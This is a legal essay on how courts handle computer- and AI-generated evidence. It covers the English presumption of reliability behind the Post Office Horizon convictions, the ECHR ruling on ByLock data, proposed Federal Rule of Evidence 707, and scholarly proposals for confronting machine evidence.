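An American prosecutor who offers a computer's output must produce some evidence that the process behind it works. In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that the computer was working, and a defendant who disagrees has to find evidence of a fault. The Ministry of Justice, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), summarized this as "the computer is always right," unless someone can show it is not. Courts applying that presumption convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices, using figures from Horizon, a faulty accounting system.

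### From proof to presumption

English law used to put the burden on the party offering computer evidence. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party could use a computer-produced document to prove a fact only after showing that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy.

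In 1997 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms, advised Parliament to repeal section 69 without replacing it. The repeal took effect in 2000. Courts then relied on a common law presumption that the computer was operating correctly at the relevant time. If a defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it worked.

Section 69 was a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords allowed a store detective who was not a computer expert to testify that the computer behind the shop's tills was working properly. A Post Office manager might have satisfied the section in a similar way. But someone would have had to testify in court that Horizon worked, and a defense lawyer could have asked how that person knew.

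### How a shortfall became a crime

The Post Office began installing Fujitsu's Horizon system in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran branches under contract, entered each sale, payment and cash delivery into it. At the end of each accounting period, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have, and the sub-postmaster counted what was there. If the count was lower, the Post Office treated the difference as a shortfall and usually demanded that the sub-postmaster pay it.

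A sub-postmaster who could neither explain the shortfall nor pay it risked losing the branch by reporting it, but signing accounts that hid it was false accounting. The Post Office also brought many of the prosecutions itself, so the organization that claimed to have lost the money decided what to investigate and disclose.

A bug discovered at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland shows how Horizon could create a false shortfall. In 2015 a sub-postmistress recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not move on, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The system now showed £32,000 received, but she had only £8,000, so she appeared to be £24,000 short.

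Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. She was better placed than most sub-postmasters, because she had her own computer expert and her lawyer was able to cross-examine Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer. The defense knew about one bug, which had affected a branch in Falkirk, but Jenkins testified that Fujitsu had fixed it. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

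Shortly before the trial, Jenkins had written a report about another bug, which affected about 60 branches. The Post Office's lawyers had the report but did not give it to the defense. The bug could not explain Misra's shortfall, because it was in a newer version of Horizon than the one she had used, but her lawyer could have questioned Jenkins about it. The defense was able to cross-examine a live witness under oath, but this helped Misra little without Fujitsu's records.

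Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that most sub-postmasters were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to find faults in the system. Lee Castleton represented himself when the Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £25,000. He lost, and the court ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000.

### What Fujitsu's error log revealed

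The records came out in a civil case that Alan Bates and 554 other sub-postmasters brought against the Post Office. Their lawyers asked for the Known Error Log, a database in which Fujitsu's support staff described problems with Horizon and how to deal with them. The Post Office's lawyers initially questioned whether the log existed, and also argued that it was irrelevant and belonged to Fujitsu. The claimants eventually obtained it, along with many of Fujitsu's internal fault reports.

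These documents allowed the claimants' expert to trace particular bugs to particular branches. In the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), Justice Peter Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's data remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. Fraser compared the Post Office's continuing denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat." An appendix, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the faults and the years in which they occurred, starting with the one Jenkins had described before Misra's trial.

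In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made a fair trial impossible in those cases. The Law Gazette reports that, in total, more than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015.

Parliament dealt with most of the remaining cases through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without a court examining each one. The convictions had to meet certain conditions, such as the type of offense and the use of Horizon at the branch. Ministers accepted that this would clear some people who had stolen money. That was probably unavoidable, since many years had passed and the main evidence of theft was often the same accounts that nobody could trust anymore.

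The Act does not cover Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program that ran on floppy disks. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the people convicted on Capture's figures, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the first of these cases was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing the appeal. The convicted woman has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

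### Was the presumption to blame?

There are good reasons to doubt that repealing section 69 caused the scandal. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case involving a sub-postmaster. BCS, the professional body for computing, quotes the ministry's view that the miscarriages of justice came from "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence," which a different presumption would not have prevented.

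The ministry is right that the Post Office already had a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defense, but the presumption made that duty easier to neglect. Even if no one cites the presumption in court, a prosecutor who does not have to prove that a system works has little reason to ask its maker for an error log. The defendant needs the log to show that the system may have failed, but a judge may refuse to order disclosure unless the defendant can first give a reason to think it failed.

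A requirement to prove that the system worked would have put the burden of showing Horizon's reliability on the Post Office from the start, but a determined prosecutor could still have called a witness who didn't mention the bugs.

### The review stalls

The ministry asked for views on the presumption from January to April 2025. It wanted to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud detectors, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It put breathalyzer readouts in the second group. That is hard to justify, because a breathalyzer's software calculates an alcohol level from a sensor's signal, and American defendants have found faults in that kind of code. The ministry probably wanted to save court time. It noted that prosecutors use computer evidence in large numbers of driving cases, and proving that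 the machine worked in each of them could be slow.

Some respondents wanted a much bigger change. Probable Futures, a research project, argued in its submission that prosecutors and software developers should have to prove that a system is reliable, and that prosecutors should treat the known errors of probabilistic technology as evidence favorable to the defense.

The ministry promised a summary of the responses "in due course." Nearly a year after the review closed, Beamish told the Lords that he thought the government had put the subject in the "too hard to deal with" category. By then some peers were trying to change the law. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. In March she offered a more flexible version, under which a court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could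 reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

Lord Arbuthnot, another longtime supporter of the sub-postmasters, believed after meeting the minister that she preferred to use the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. Hansard also records his account of a letter in which she said that France requires digital evidence to be shown reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot pointed out that criminal courts in those countries had not stopped functioning. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and the bill became law without it.

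The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly, according to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026). That concern is a fair objection to bringing back section 69 but a poor one to Chakrabarti's second amendment, under which most evidence would have been admitted unchallenged.

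The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The draft is meant to help courts comply with two sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Under one of them, section 129, machine output that depends on information a person supplied is inadmissible unless someone proves that the information was accurate. The section would cover a mislabeled vial in a laboratory case, but it would not have applied to the Dalmellington bug, because the sub-postmistress entered the right amount and Horizon multiplied it.

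So if the draft only enforces the existing sections, it will not change the presumption. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which came into force on October 5, did not change the part of the rules on hearsay. The presumption that applied when Misra stood trial therefore remains in force after the review and the bill.

In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a computer error could argue their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Changing the burden of proof does not fully solve this problem, because a prosecutor could meet the new burden with an expert and a validation study, and the defendant would still need the underlying records to respond.

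### ByLock: convictions based on data the defense never saw

The European Court of Human Rights addressed access to the underlying records in a case about ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. After a failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, the government blamed followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen and claimed that only they used the app. Turkish intelligence officers obtained data from ByLock's server, and the authorities used it to identify about 100,000 users. People found to have downloaded the app faced terrorism charges regardless of what their messages contained, according to JURIST's *ECHR rules Turkey breached rights convention in ByLock messaging app case* (2023).

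In 2017 a court convicted Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher whom the government had dismissed by emergency decree, of belonging to an armed terrorist organization and sentenced him to more than six years in prison. The decisive evidence was his alleged use of the ByLock app, which he denied. The evidence also included his bank account and trade union membership.

He had reports stating that he was a user, but not the raw data behind them. This was a serious gap because a record of a connection to ByLock's server did not always mean that someone had used the app. In December 2017 Ankara's chief prosecutor announced that other apps had redirected 11,480 people's phones to the server without their knowledge. A defendant could not check for such a mistake using a report that only listed him as a user.

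In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found by 16 votes to 1 that Türkiye had violated Yalçınkaya's right to a fair trial, according to the court's press release, *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023). According to Global Law Experts, the main failings were that the case file did not include the data the security services had collected and that the Turkish courts disregarded Yalçınkaya's request for it. An analysis by Statewatch, a civil liberties group, also notes the lack of an independent expert examination.

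The judges accepted that a state may have good reasons, such as national security, to withhold some material, but its courts must then explain the refusal and make up for the disadvantage to the defense. The Turkish courts could have let Yalçınkaya see the decrypted material about him, or had an independent expert check whether the data were intact. They also needed to answer his specific objections, including that intelligence officers had held the data for months before a court had any control over it. They had done none of this adequately.

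### Equality between the parties

The European Convention on Human Rights has its own confrontation right in Article 6(3)(d), which lets defendants examine the witnesses against them. But the Grand Chamber found the violation under the more general guarantee in Article 6(1). That guarantee includes "equality of arms," which means each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage to the other.

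Under this approach, it was enough that the prosecution's case rested on data that the defense had no real chance to test. The judges could therefore avoid most of the questions that have occupied American courts, such as whether ByLock's server had made a statement, who the declarant was, and whether anyone had created the data chiefly for use at a trial. The American exception for machine-generated data would have been irrelevant.

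The equality of arms argument helps a defendant most when the state has the records, as it did in Turkey. It helps less clearly in cases like the Cybercheck prosecutions, where neither side had the data. A defendant could still argue that a trial is unfair if nobody can test the main evidence, but that argument rests more on the right to challenge evidence than on equality of arms.

Access to the data would not have solved everything, because even a perfect record of someone's app use cannot show that the person knowingly and willingly belonged to a terrorist organization. Turkish courts had treated use of ByLock as practically automatic proof of this. By 11 votes to 6, the Grand Chamber also found a violation of Article 7, which forbids punishment without law.

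The ruling has had limited effect in Turkey. The Grand Chamber called for changes to how Turkish courts handle ByLock evidence when about 8,500 similar applications were pending. A Turkish court retried Yalçınkaya in 2024 and convicted him again. In 2025 the European court found the same kind of unfairness in the trials of 239 more people (Courthouse News, *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism*, 2025). The Convention also binds the United Kingdom, so an English defendant can make Yalçınkaya's argument while the presumption remains in force.

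### Canada's guidance and draft rules

Canada is giving judges more specific instructions about AI. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the council, which oversees federally appointed judges, published guidance on digital evidence on October 20, 2026, with checklists for "acknowledged," "unacknowledged" and "indirect" AI evidence. Ontario has drafted rules for civil cases that nearly reverse the English presumption. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that a court could require a party offering AI-generated evidence to identify the system, its training data and the prompts, and to support its validity and reliability. If a court found that a party had not disclosed that its material was AI-generated, it would presume the material inadmissible. Prompts can reveal a lawyer's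 strategy. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the drafting committee, says that courts will not force parties to reveal them but may refuse to admit the evidence if they don't. This seems a good compromise, since a party can keep its prompts private by giving up the evidence.

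## Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is the closest American counterpart to Ontario's draft. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which recommends changes to those rules, published a first version for comment in August 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026. Neither version is in force. If adopted, the rule would bind only federal courts. State courts handled most of the TrueAllele, ShotSpotter and Cybercheck cases, but many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones.

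### How AI output avoids Rule 702

Under Rule 702, a party that calls an expert must convince the judge that the expert's methods are more likely than not reliable. If the expert used AI, the judge considers the AI as part of the method. But the rule governs expert testimony, and a party might offer AI output without calling an expert.

It can do this in two ways. One is to call a lay witness, who testifies without claiming expertise. Furman, the committee's chair, gives the example of a person who "pressed the button" on a face-recognition program and has no idea how it works. Baumgart, the detective in *Weeden*, was in a similar position with the ShotSpotter summary. The other is to use a certificate under Rule 902(13), which lets a party authenticate a computer record with a written statement from a qualified person that the process behind it produces accurate results.

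In both situations the judge applies only the lower test for authentication. A judge who thinks a program is probably wrong could still find that it passes, because a reasonable jury might disagree.

The committee doubts that hearsay law can fill the gap. It also considered amending Rule 702, but that rule had changed as recently as 2023 and applies to every kind of expert, so a provision just for machines would have fit poorly.

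### The two drafts compared

The August 2025 version had two sentences, and the May 2026 version has five subdivisions. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, reproduces the August 2025 version.

| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" | Any "product of artificial intelligence," with a definition |
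| When the rule applies | No expert testifies, but Rule 702 would apply if a witness gave the same opinion | The same |
| What the party must show | Whatever Rule 702(a)–(d) requires | The same four requirements, written out in the rule |
| How the party can show it | Not specified | Ordinarily through an expert; through "other proof" in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | Not in the text | Reasonable notice, giving the other side a fair chance to respond |
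| Exemption | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof |

The four requirements are that the evidence will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

Most people who commented on the first version thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee wanted to make clear that the rule does not cover faxes, emails or data copied from a phone. It took its new definition from a 2020 federal statute that defines AI as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" to meet goals set by people.

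The narrower wording may exclude some evidence that the rule was supposed to cover. When the committee agreed to have a rule drafted, one example of machine-generated evidence was a program's conclusions about DNA, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024). A prosecutor could now argue that a likelihood ratio from TrueAllele is a statistical measurement, not a prediction. The defense could reply that the committee's explanatory note also describes AI as drawing inferences from data, which is what TrueAllele does. An accounting system like Horizon would probably fall outside the definition.

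Critics had also found "simple scientific instruments" vague. The new exemption uses judicial notice, the procedure by which a judge accepts a fact that nobody can reasonably dispute. Courts already take judicial notice of distances from Google Maps. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, objected that judicial notice is very subjective. Roth, whom the committee consulted, expected courts to settle on a list of accepted technologies after a transition period.

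The committee spent more effort on whether to require an expert. Its reporter, the Fordham law professor Daniel Capra, wrote three versions:

- Version One would always require an expert to persuade the judge that the AI is reliable.
- Version Two would ordinarily require this, but would let the judge rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances.
- Version Three would require an expert to testify at trial as well, so that the other side had someone to cross-examine.

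Members preferred Version Two. Version Three comes closest to what the Confrontation Clause gives a defendant when the witness is human, but it would make Rule 707 almost redundant, because Rule 702 already applies whenever an expert testifies.

Under Version Two, the expert might never testify before the jury. Roth assumed that a party could "provide" an expert through an affidavit, as parties sometimes do in *Daubert* hearings. A prosecutor could then satisfy the judge with an affidavit and present the AI's output to the jury through a lay witness. The defense would still have no witness at trial who could explain the output.

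The notice provision improves on the first version, which dealt with notice only in the accompanying note. But it covers only evidence that a party intends to offer, so it leaves out the face-recognition searches in *Arteaga* and *Miles*. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not realize before trial that an expert will be necessary.

### What the judge is supposed to examine

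The draft comes with a committee note, which explains a rule to judges but is not part of its text. The note lists five things that a judge will usually need to consider:

1. Whether the inputs are good enough to produce a valid result. For example, the data used to train the system should represent the population involved in the case.
2. Whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case.
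3. What records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.
4. Whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it, perhaps through research licenses.
5. Whether the opposing party has enough information about how and why the process works, including the kind of information a human expert would have to disclose.

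This good list covers most of the questions that should have been asked in the state court cases. Cybercheck would do badly on the third item because its maker did not keep the data behind the locations it reported. The fourth would have drawn attention to Perlin's part in writing most of the peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele. The list does not include source code, so a defendant who wanted it would have to argue that it was necessary for independent evaluation or for understanding how the program works.

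The note also discusses systems whose results nobody can explain. It attributes this to a machine having "developed the ability to program itself," which is rather misleading. Engineers design a neural network's training procedure, which then adjusts millions or billions of numbers to improve the network's answers. The engineers can inspect all the numbers and still not know why the network matched one face and rejected another.

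If nobody can explain the process, the judge should "in most cases" find that the party has not shown that it is reliable. The committee compares this to an expert who relies on experience, who must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion and cannot just cite 30 years in the job. Under the note, a party can instead use an expert to show how the machine was trained and establish, for instance through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

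This exception could easily become the usual way to admit AI output. Most modern AI systems are unexplainable in the committee's sense, including the face-recognition programs and chatbots that lawyers are most likely to encounter. If judges apply the general statement strictly, they will exclude nearly all such output. Otherwise, the outcome of most disputes will depend on the quality of the validation studies.

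### What the note offers in place of cross-examination

The committee does not claim that its rule solves the confrontation problem. It acknowledges in the note that jurors can weigh an expert's testimony after hearing the cross-examination, while AI output may be harder to attack, and concludes that "the inability to cross-examine is a concern."

The note suggests several substitutes. The opposing party can present data, reports or an expert of its own. It may also be able to impeach the AI by showing that its outputs contradict each other or are wrong on a specific point. The committee compares this to Rule 806, which lets a party attack the credibility of an absent declarant as if that person had testified. The judge should also consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and not to assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

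Impeachment could work well with the right material. Cybercheck's two reports on Mendoza would have been damaging in front of a jury, and the three different answers Schopf got from Copilot are similar material. But a party needs access to the system, or to its earlier outputs, to find such contradictions. The instruction telling jurors that the machine can make mistakes seems less useful, because they would probably have guessed that, and it doesn't include how often the mistakes happen.

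### Supporters and critics

The committee received 59 written comments by its February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it if the committee made changes, and 27 opposed it.

The Justice Department would prefer no Rule 707. Shapiro told the committee that parties offering AI evidence without an expert remained an "anticipatory problem" that had not yet appeared in court. The department believes judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. It also worries about common tools that combine AI with other technology, and it defines AI differently from the draft.

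Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, disagreed. She said federal defenders were already seeing this evidence, and the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association also told the committee that the problem exists today. Owens gave the example of Cellebrite, which police use to extract data from phones. A plain copy of a phone's contents might not need an expert. But if police use an AI tool to identify patterns or infer relationships in those contents, the tool is doing an analyst's work, and Owens thought it should meet an analyst's standard. Roth drew the same distinction and pointed out that a judge could currently admit the tool's conclusion about a suspect's key contacts through a lay witness, which she called untenable.

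Owens has the stronger argument. A shortage of court rulings is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because a defense lawyer who does not know that AI produced a chart of contacts has no reason to object to it. Rule 611 also leaves the matter to each judge's discretion, and judges who trust the technology are the least likely to use the rule.

The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output often functions like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm that favors free markets, applauded this goal but urged the committee to reject the text. It said the rule would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence.

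Other critics had a similar fear, odd as it sounds for a rule that adds a requirement. At present, a lawyer who offers an AI's opinion without an expert risks having the judge insist on one. The August 2025 version could be read as official permission to omit the expert. The committee responded in the new note that the rule is "not intended to encourage" parties to replace live experts with AI, and that parties will ordinarily be unable to meet its standards without an expert. This should deter most lawyers, though much depends on how often judges find the circumstances exceptional.

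Other critics wanted standards designed for machines. In testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for its first hearing, one witness objected that readers would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. Capra thought separate standards would be difficult in practice because experts often rely on AI themselves, and a judge would then have to apply one set of standards to the AI and another to the expert.

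Another witness, in testimony for the second hearing (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026), noted that many programs are built on ChatGPT and asked whether OpenAI would have to hand over its training materials or source code. The redraft does not settle this, and its note refers lawyers to the rules of civil and criminal procedure for their duties before trial.

### Can a validation study replace an expert?

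Commenters also disagreed about the role of experts. Some argued that AI evidence should never be admissible unless an expert has vouched for the system. Others thought that unbiased validation tests could be enough, or that AI might one day be "self-validating." The last suggestion is hard to accept if it means trusting a system's assessment of itself, as Copilot's "You bet" to Schopf illustrates. Validation tests are a more serious alternative, and a simple calculation shows roughly how much they can prove.

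Suppose a company tests its program on 300 samples whose true answers are known, and the program gets every one right. The program may still make errors. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 22% for an error rate of 0.5% and about 4.9% for an error rate of 1%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore rules out only error rates above roughly 1%. To rule out rates above 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

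Whether a 1% false-match rate is acceptable depends on how the police use the program. If they compare a suspect's photograph with those of 1,000 innocent people, the program will produce about ten false matches. The same rate might be acceptable if other evidence had already identified one person and the police used the program only to confirm that identification.

The calculation also assumes that all 300 trials tested for the same kind of error. If half of the samples were true matches, only the other 150 could have revealed a false match, and the false-match rate could be as high as 2%. The trials must also be independent. If the company used ten photographs of each of 30 people, and the program tends to get all ten photographs of a person right or all ten wrong, the test is closer to 30 trials than to 300. The program could then have an error rate of nearly 10% despite a perfect score.

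Even then, the 1% limit holds only for samples like those in the study and for the version of the program the company tested.

A study can still show a court how often a program fails, which an expert often cannot. A jury would learn more from 300 tests than from an expert who calls the program reliable without knowing its failure rate.

But a study finished before the crime cannot show how the police used the program in the case. The draft's fourth requirement is that the output reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts, and Version Two allows "other proof" of this too. Someone still has to explain why this sample resembles the tested ones, which version of the program the police ran and who chose its settings. The committee could let studies establish that a method is generally reliable but require a witness to testify about how the police used it. The defense could then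 question the witness about human mistakes and examine the study data for the program's errors.

The rule would apply to defendants as well as prosecutors. A defendant with a favorable result from an AI program might be unable to afford the expert needed to present it.

### Where the proposal stands

The committee began studying AI in 2023 and agreed in November 2024 to have a rule drafted. On May 2, 2025, it voted eight to one for the proposal, according to The Sedona Conference's *WG13 Webinar on Agentic AI and Potential Changes*. The Standing Committee, which supervises the judiciary's rule-making, agreed to publish it that June. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* reports that the Justice Department cast the only vote against, and quotes Furman as saying, "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved."

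The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had received no public comments by November 5, 2025, nearly three months after publication, according to its agenda book. Five witnesses spoke at the first hearing, on January 15, 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026) reported that lawyers there were skeptical. The second hearing, two weeks later, brought the most extensive opposition so far. In *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It*, Overley (2026) thought the criticism was constructive enough that it might improve the rule's chances.

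On May 7, 2026, the committee agreed that the redraft had changed so much that it would need a new round of public comment. It decided to wait because members first wanted to hear from technologists and practicing lawyers about how to define AI and how a party might prove that a system is reliable. They planned a small conference for the fall, which would also cover a separate draft rule on deepfakes, an issue of forgery rather than reliability. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of corporations and defense lawyers, described the conference as a chance to decide whether either rule was necessary and, if so, how to make it workable for companies as technology changes.

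An official notice republished by Govly (2026) set the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' meeting for October 15, 2026, in Boston. It is not yet clear what the committee decided about Rule 707. The following day, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta, but these concerned deepfakes. The committee's draft minutes should give its own account of the meeting. Last year, it attached its draft minutes to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), dated December 1.

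Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project because of the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI, though this is a journalist's assessment and not a committee vote.

Even if the committee goes ahead, the rule is years away. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule could not take effect until more than three years later. Furman told the committee that a rule published in the summer of 2026 would take effect on December 1, 2028, at the earliest. On the same schedule, a version published in the summer of 2027 could not take effect before December 2029.

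## Four scholarly proposals for confronting a machine

Four legal scholars have proposed ways for defendants to challenge a machine without depending on Rule 707. Andrea Roth, Benjamin Welton and Ronald Coleman rely at least partly on the Confrontation Clause, while Jeffrey Bellin would expand the definition of hearsay.

In *Human Confrontation*, Coleman (2026) imagines a murder investigation with almost no people in it. Robots search the scene for DNA, and drones fly the samples to a laboratory, where robotic arms test them. An AI system declares a match with a profile in a criminal database, and a language model writes the report. The prosecutor offers the report at trial and asks whom the defendant could even confront. Coleman calls the example a simplified extrapolation of current practice.

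To compare the four proposals, suppose that the matching system works like TrueAllele and gave a likelihood ratio of one million against the defendant. Suppose also that one of these things went wrong:

- A robot at the scene put the wrong barcode on a swab.
- The matching program assumed that the DNA came from two people, but it came from three.
- The language model wrote that the odds are a million to one that the DNA is the defendant's, which is not what a likelihood ratio means.

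A court that follows *Washington*, the Fourth Circuit's chromatograph case, could admit the report with a written certificate that the process is accurate. The prosecution would not have to call anyone the defense could question about these errors.

### Whether a machine can be a witness

The Confrontation Clause covers "witnesses," so anyone who wants to apply it to this report must explain how a machine could be one. Roth answers with a historical comparison. Justices of the peace used to take sworn statements in private, and prosecutors used them at trial in place of live testimony. The statements looked impressive, but the accused could not challenge them. Roth thinks convicting someone on a machine's untested output is much the same.

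In *Meaningful Machine Confrontation*, Welton (2024) mostly assumes the right exists and considers how it would work. But he also answers the objection that a machine cannot intend to create evidence. He doubts that the machine's intent matters, because the primary purpose test is objective. For example, if police arrest a suspect and then run blurry surveillance footage through face recognition, the purpose is to produce evidence for trial.

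Coleman argues that a machine's report should get the same treatment as the human report it replaces. Otherwise, a crime laboratory could avoid confrontation by automating its analysts' jobs. He does not think the laboratory's motive should matter, because the defendant loses the same right either way.

His own example is harder to call testimonial than the face-recognition one, because the laboratory was searching a database for an unknown killer. Four justices in *Williams* thought that a report was testimonial only if its main purpose was to accuse a particular person, though Coleman notes that it is unclear whether this view survives. A second test after the arrest, comparing the sample with the defendant's own DNA, would be much easier to call testimonial.

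Clark (2024), in *Confronting Algorithms*, worries that people who hand morally serious tasks to AI will avoid facing their responsibility. He favors practices he calls "conscience catchers," which make people bear the moral weight of what they do, including what they delegate. According to Coleman, Clark warns that it would be a "mistake" to define what algorithms do as testimony. In the DNA case, for example, if the law treats the language model as the accuser, the prosecutor and the head of the laboratory can more easily act as if the accusation is not theirs.

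But refusing to call the output testimony could leave the defendant, like Dwonne Washington, with no right to question anyone.

One way to meet Clark's concern is to treat the report as a person's statement. Coleman would accept this as a fallback. An engineer who designed the robots, for instance, could count as the declarant of whatever they report. Coleman admits that courts have shown little interest in the idea, and Roth objects to treating programmers as declarants. The person who decided to send the report to prosecutors is a better candidate, and Coleman's main proposal would have someone like that testify.

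### Records, code and hands-on tests

Roth would match the safeguard to the kind of error. Her safeguards include standards for designing and operating machines, access before trial, reliability rules, impeachment and testing in court, jury instructions, and rules requiring corroboration. The duties would fall on different people at different times. A software company would have to follow design standards before any particular crime took place, while a prosecutor would have to hand over information once there was a defendant.

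Welton describes some of Roth's more specific ideas. Programmers might have to testify before a scientific commission whenever their software changed. Defendants could send written questions about matters such as error rates and get the machine's earlier outputs. Roth would justify live testimony on the ground that jurors need help judging how the machine might have gone wrong.

Earlier outputs could be very valuable in the DNA case. If the laboratory first ran the program assuming three contributors, got a weak result, and then tried two, the defense would want both runs. Prosecutors might not volunteer such material. In *People v. Knight* (2020), a New York face-recognition case, they disclosed the top 13 possible matches and withheld the other 230, according to Welton.

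The flexibility of Roth's proposal is also a weakness, because a judge would have to decide which safeguards are enough. *Crawford* took away judges' power to excuse confrontation whenever they found a statement reliable, but under Roth's proposal a judge who trusts DNA software might accept a validation study and a few written answers as enough. Roth would probably answer that the judge should consider whether the defense had a meaningful chance to impeach the machine, rather than whether the machine was right. That is a better test than the reliability test in *Roberts*, but judges who do not understand the machine will struggle to apply it.

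Welton tries to make the choice more predictable. He argues that a lawyer should look at how a machine works before deciding what to request, much as they would plan different questions for different witnesses.

| Feature of the machine | Example | What Welton thinks is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| It learned from examples | Face recognition | Error rates, training data and hands-on tests |
| Its code is very long or tangled | TrueAllele | Sometimes a programmer's testimony in place of a full code review |
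| It combines many inputs | Plane-crash simulation | A chance to change the inputs and compare results |
| Nobody can recreate the input | Lie detector | The operator's testimony and records of the procedure |
| Its operator makes judgment calls | Face-recognition search with an edited photograph | The operator's testimony and all earlier outputs |
| Its parts wear out | ShotSpotter's microphones | Maintenance records and new tests |

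The first row addresses a common objection to code disclosure, that code may explain nothing about a learned model. Welton largely agrees, because the code shows how engineers trained the model but not the rule it learned. He would usually prefer to see the error rates and training data, or to let the defense choose inputs and run the model on them.

He also thinks courts exaggerate the difficulty of finding the right programmer to call. Software companies normally keep a record of who wrote each line of code and when. The record can be misleading, because the last person to change a line may only have added a space, but engineers use it every day to find out who understands a component.

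The defense would need a different kind of access to find each of the three errors in the DNA example. If the laboratory discloses the matching program's output, an expert can compare it with the report and see in minutes that the language model misdescribed the likelihood ratio. The defense does not need to know why the model made that mistake, and reading its code would not reveal the reason.

Testing the assumed number of contributors requires running the matching program. An expert could rerun it with three people instead of two, and the ratio might fall sharply, as it did in the California case about the plastic bag.

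Neither method would reveal the wrong barcode. The program would give the same answer every time because the data did come from that swab. The defense would need the robot's video or location log, which exists only if the designers made the robot keep one. Roth's standards for design and operation could require such a record. Welton's approach works less well here because he mostly assumes the information exists. He recognizes that it may not, for example when a company trained a model on data that is no longer available, but he leaves open whether the judge should then exclude the evidence. Without exclusion, a company like Cybercheck's maker could defeat the defense's right of access by keeping no records.

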